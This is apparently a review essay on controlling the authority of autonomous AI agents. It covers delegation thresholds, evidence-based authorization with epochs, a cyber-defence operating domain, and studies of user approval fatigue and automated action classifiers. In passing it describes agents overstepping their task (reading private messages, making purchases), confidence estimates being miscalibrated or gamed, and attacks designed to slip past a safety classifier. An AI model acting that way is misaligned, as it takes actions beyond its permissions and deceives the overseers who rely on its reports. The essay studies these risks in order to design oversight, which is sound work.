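If the agent is 99% confident that an action passes each of the four tests, the chance that it passes all four is between 96% and 99%, depending on how much the possible failures overlap. If the company requires 95% confidence for a routine server, the agent may restart it. If the company requires 99.5% for the customer database, the agent must ask first.

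During the freeze, the restart fails the fourth test, so the agent must refer the decision to someone who can authorize an exception, however confident it is about the other three tests. Meanwhile, it can still take actions inside the envelope, such as copying logs and drafting an incident report.

The proposal has not been tested. It includes a design for a benchmark that would change one condition of a task at a time, for example by replacing a current policy document with an outdated one or removing the agent's permission to carry out its plan. Researchers would then compare agents that get more time to think with agents that get explicit rules. The prediction is that extra thinking will not help an agent that lacks a rule. This seems plausible, because an agent could not infer from a stalled server that there was a freeze nobody had told it about.

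### Authority that follows the evidence

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* starts from the evidence that justified the agent's permissions. Its central distinction is between evidence that is valid and evidence that applies now:

usable evidence = evidence that is valid and fits present conditions
current authority ≤ the ceiling set by the owner

The control software works in four steps:

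1. It discards evidence that has expired or does not fit the present conditions.
2. It checks which claims the remaining evidence supports, such as "this agent restarts servers safely".
3. It applies the owner's policy to those claims and the current conditions to decide what the agent may do.
4. If the agent's authority has changed, it raises a version number, called the epoch. A gateway then rejects any action approved under an earlier epoch.

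Suppose the company relied on 400 successful restarts of healthy servers. That record is still valid at 3 a.m., but it does not apply to a server that may be under attack, so it no longer supports the claim. The policy then limits the agent to diagnosing and recommending. The freeze has the same effect, because the policy forbids restarts during a freeze whatever the evidence.

If the agent had queued a restart under epoch 41, just before the alert, the gateway would reject it under epoch 42. Once staff rule out an attack and the freeze ends, the old evidence applies again and the agent can regain its authority, up to the same ceiling.

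This proposal has a working prototype, a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. In scripted tests, the agent's authority shrank when market conditions no longer matched the evidence, and recovered later. Irrelevant changes did not affect it, and the gateway stopped outdated orders before they reached the broker. These tests show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules prevent losses. Enforcement across many machines and the gradual expansion of authority exist only as designs. The evaluation did not cover a preliminary version for security teams, so use in cyber defence is also untested.

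The scheme also needs someone to record the assumptions behind each piece of evidence. If nobody noted that the 400 restarts involved only healthy servers, the agent would keep its authority during the attack. The scheme therefore moves the difficulty of listing conditions from the permissions to the evidence. That may still be an improvement, because the people who run a test know more about its conditions than about everything the agent might encounter later.

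### An operating domain for cyber defence

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, adapt the operational design domain to agents that defend computer networks. Their domain is a set of permitted combinations:

domain ⊆ assets × times × data sensitivity × responses

Four kinds of asset, three kinds of time window, three levels of sensitivity and five responses make 180 combinations, and the company permits some of them. In the paper's example, an agent may isolate a single non-production computer from the network during an approved quiet period, but not at forbidden times such as change freezes. If the company also permitted restarts, the agent could restart a suitable server on a quiet night under the same restrictions.

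The agent is always in one of four states. It can be limited to giving advice, allowed to take actions that staff can quickly reverse, allowed to take high-impact actions that are authorized in advance and reviewed afterwards, or halted by someone. During the freeze, it would drop to the advisory state and propose a response to the security team.

Only this design has a built-in exception for emergencies. If there are strong signs of ransomware and a recent check has shown that the relevant systems are trustworthy, the design can temporarily permit the agent in the example to cut the production server off from the network despite the freeze. The other two schemes would allow this only if the company had written a similar exception into its rules.

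Isolating the server is better than restarting it here because isolation can stop an attack from spreading, preserves the server's memory and is easy to undo. The alarm is also more credible during the freeze, since nobody should be renaming files in bulk that week. But an attacker who learned how the exception works could fake the signs of ransomware and make the agent isolate healthy servers.

Kang and colleagues tried the framework on two hypothetical failures. In one, an agent sees mass file-renaming on an important server and isolates the server, cutting off service to customers. The renaming was part of an approved data migration. The logs, human override and recovery plan all pass the audit, but the domain fails because it did not include the migration. Kang and colleagues suggest requiring two independent signs of ransomware and limiting the agent to giving advice when it lacks up-to-date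 information about planned changes.

In the other, a clock drifts after maintenance, so employees' one-time login codes stop working. The agent mistakes the failed logins for an attack and locks out the whole organisation before anyone can intervene. Kang and colleagues would remove this power from the agent and require two people to approve any such action. The audits show how an investigator could use the framework after a failure. They include no measurements from a real security team, so nobody knows how often an agent would wrongly invoke the exception.

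### How people grant permission now

Field data cover simpler arrangements, in which users approve actions one by one or let the agent proceed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%.

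Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but users who no longer approve each step can object only by interrupting, so a higher interruption rate does not show that experienced users catch more mistakes.

The study also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A Claude model classified the actions without information about how they combined or what checks the companies had added elsewhere.

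People already set informal conditions on what they allow AI agents to do. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners' decisions depended on an action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and the environment the agent was running in. They were more reluctant to allow destructive actions or access to sensitive data.

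Turning such judgements into rules is harder. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The first group was asked to approve each action. For the second, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

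| Method | Excessive actions blocked | Requests per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 60% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| Model reviews first | 54% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 40% | 11 | 129 seconds |

The rules did worst because most of them left the decision to the participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. People who were asked about every action allowed only 40% of the same seven actions. The experiment cannot explain this difference, and no real money or data were at stake. The result is still a warning for any scheme in which the agent must ask in many situations, because the protection then depends on how well people answer.

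### When the agent is confidently wrong

The delegation envelope depends on probabilities that a language model may estimate badly. If an agent reports 99% confidence in judgements that are right only 90% of the time, a 98% threshold will accept them, and one in ten will be wrong instead of at most one in fifty. *Toward a Science of Intent* concedes that such estimates can be miscalibrated or gamed.

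Yan measured a related problem in a classifier that matched rules to software tools based on the tools' descriptions. For "never" rules, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, because the classifier assigned high confidence to most of its mistakes. Only 3 of 120 tools fell below its confidence threshold.

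One reply is to use confidence only where a judgement is unavoidable. Ordinary software can check a calendar to see whether a change freeze is in force, but deciding whether the renamed files mean ransomware takes judgement. The company can compare past judgements of that kind with what investigators later found. This comparison works for common alarms but not for rare, severe ones, which have few past cases.

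Another approach is to let the model propose actions while separate software decides whether to carry them out. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for telecommunications networks, with verification and authorization kept outside the language model. An overconfident agent then cannot approve its own plan. But if the separate software relies on the agent's description of the situation, it may approve a plan based on the agent's mistake, so it needs its own access to the server's readings and the calendar.

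Agents can also recognise some of their own uncertainty. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but adds that it may not be asking at the right moments. These requests are therefore a useful extra safeguard but a poor basis for the threshold.

### When harmless steps add up

An action that passes every test can still do harm in combination with others. Small risks add up over many restarts, as they do across a fleet of cars. If each restart has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, 500 restarts have about a 39% chance of causing at least one. Restarting all ten of a website's servers at once also takes the site down, even though restarting them one at a time may be harmless.

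*Toward a Science of Intent* therefore adds a test for the whole sequence:

a sequence is permitted if every step is permitted and the sequence obeys its own limits

Those limits can cover the order of steps, their total risk and who performs them. For example, a company may let an employee draft or approve a payment, but not do both for the same one. For the servers, the limit could be two restarts at a time and twenty a night.

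This works well for harms that the company can count, but less well when the steps look unrelated or when several agents each take one step. If five agents each have their own counter, a limit of twenty restarts allows a hundred in total, so the agents need to share a counter. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* leaves harmful combinations of actions by several agents to future work.

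### When people approve without reading

People who are often asked for approval may stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests.

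The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier that automatically reviews the agent's actions blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Using both would have blocked 943, six more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. But the gap is large, and people tiring of the requests would explain the decline during a session. Anthropic made automatic review the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026.

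The classifier can be wrong too. It missed 12% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to get past it, and 7% after improvements. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Human reviewers did much worse in the experiment, although a user who knows about the blocked actions may read the next request more carefully.

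People's attention may be better used on fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may give people more to disagree with, but the figure shows that users don't approve everything automatically. Another option is a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent can act freely because it cannot damage anything outside. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that each new capability needs to be configured, so sandboxes suit routine work better than emergencies.

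Companies should also measure whether their reviewers are paying attention. Kang and colleagues propose using response logs and checks of the override channels to estimate the chance that a qualified person could override the agent in time. This would detect an engineer who is asleep, but not one who clicks "approve" without reading, because a careless approval can be as quick as a careful one. Companies could detect careless approvals by occasionally inserting a harmless request that looks dangerous, as Anthropic did.

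For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. In the server example, the agent could send the on-call engineer the evidence and the freeze notice, ask whether to isolate the server, and go ahead after two minutes if nobody objects. The company would have to authorize this exception before the freeze began. A restart should wait for an explicit answer, because nobody can recover the memory it wipes.
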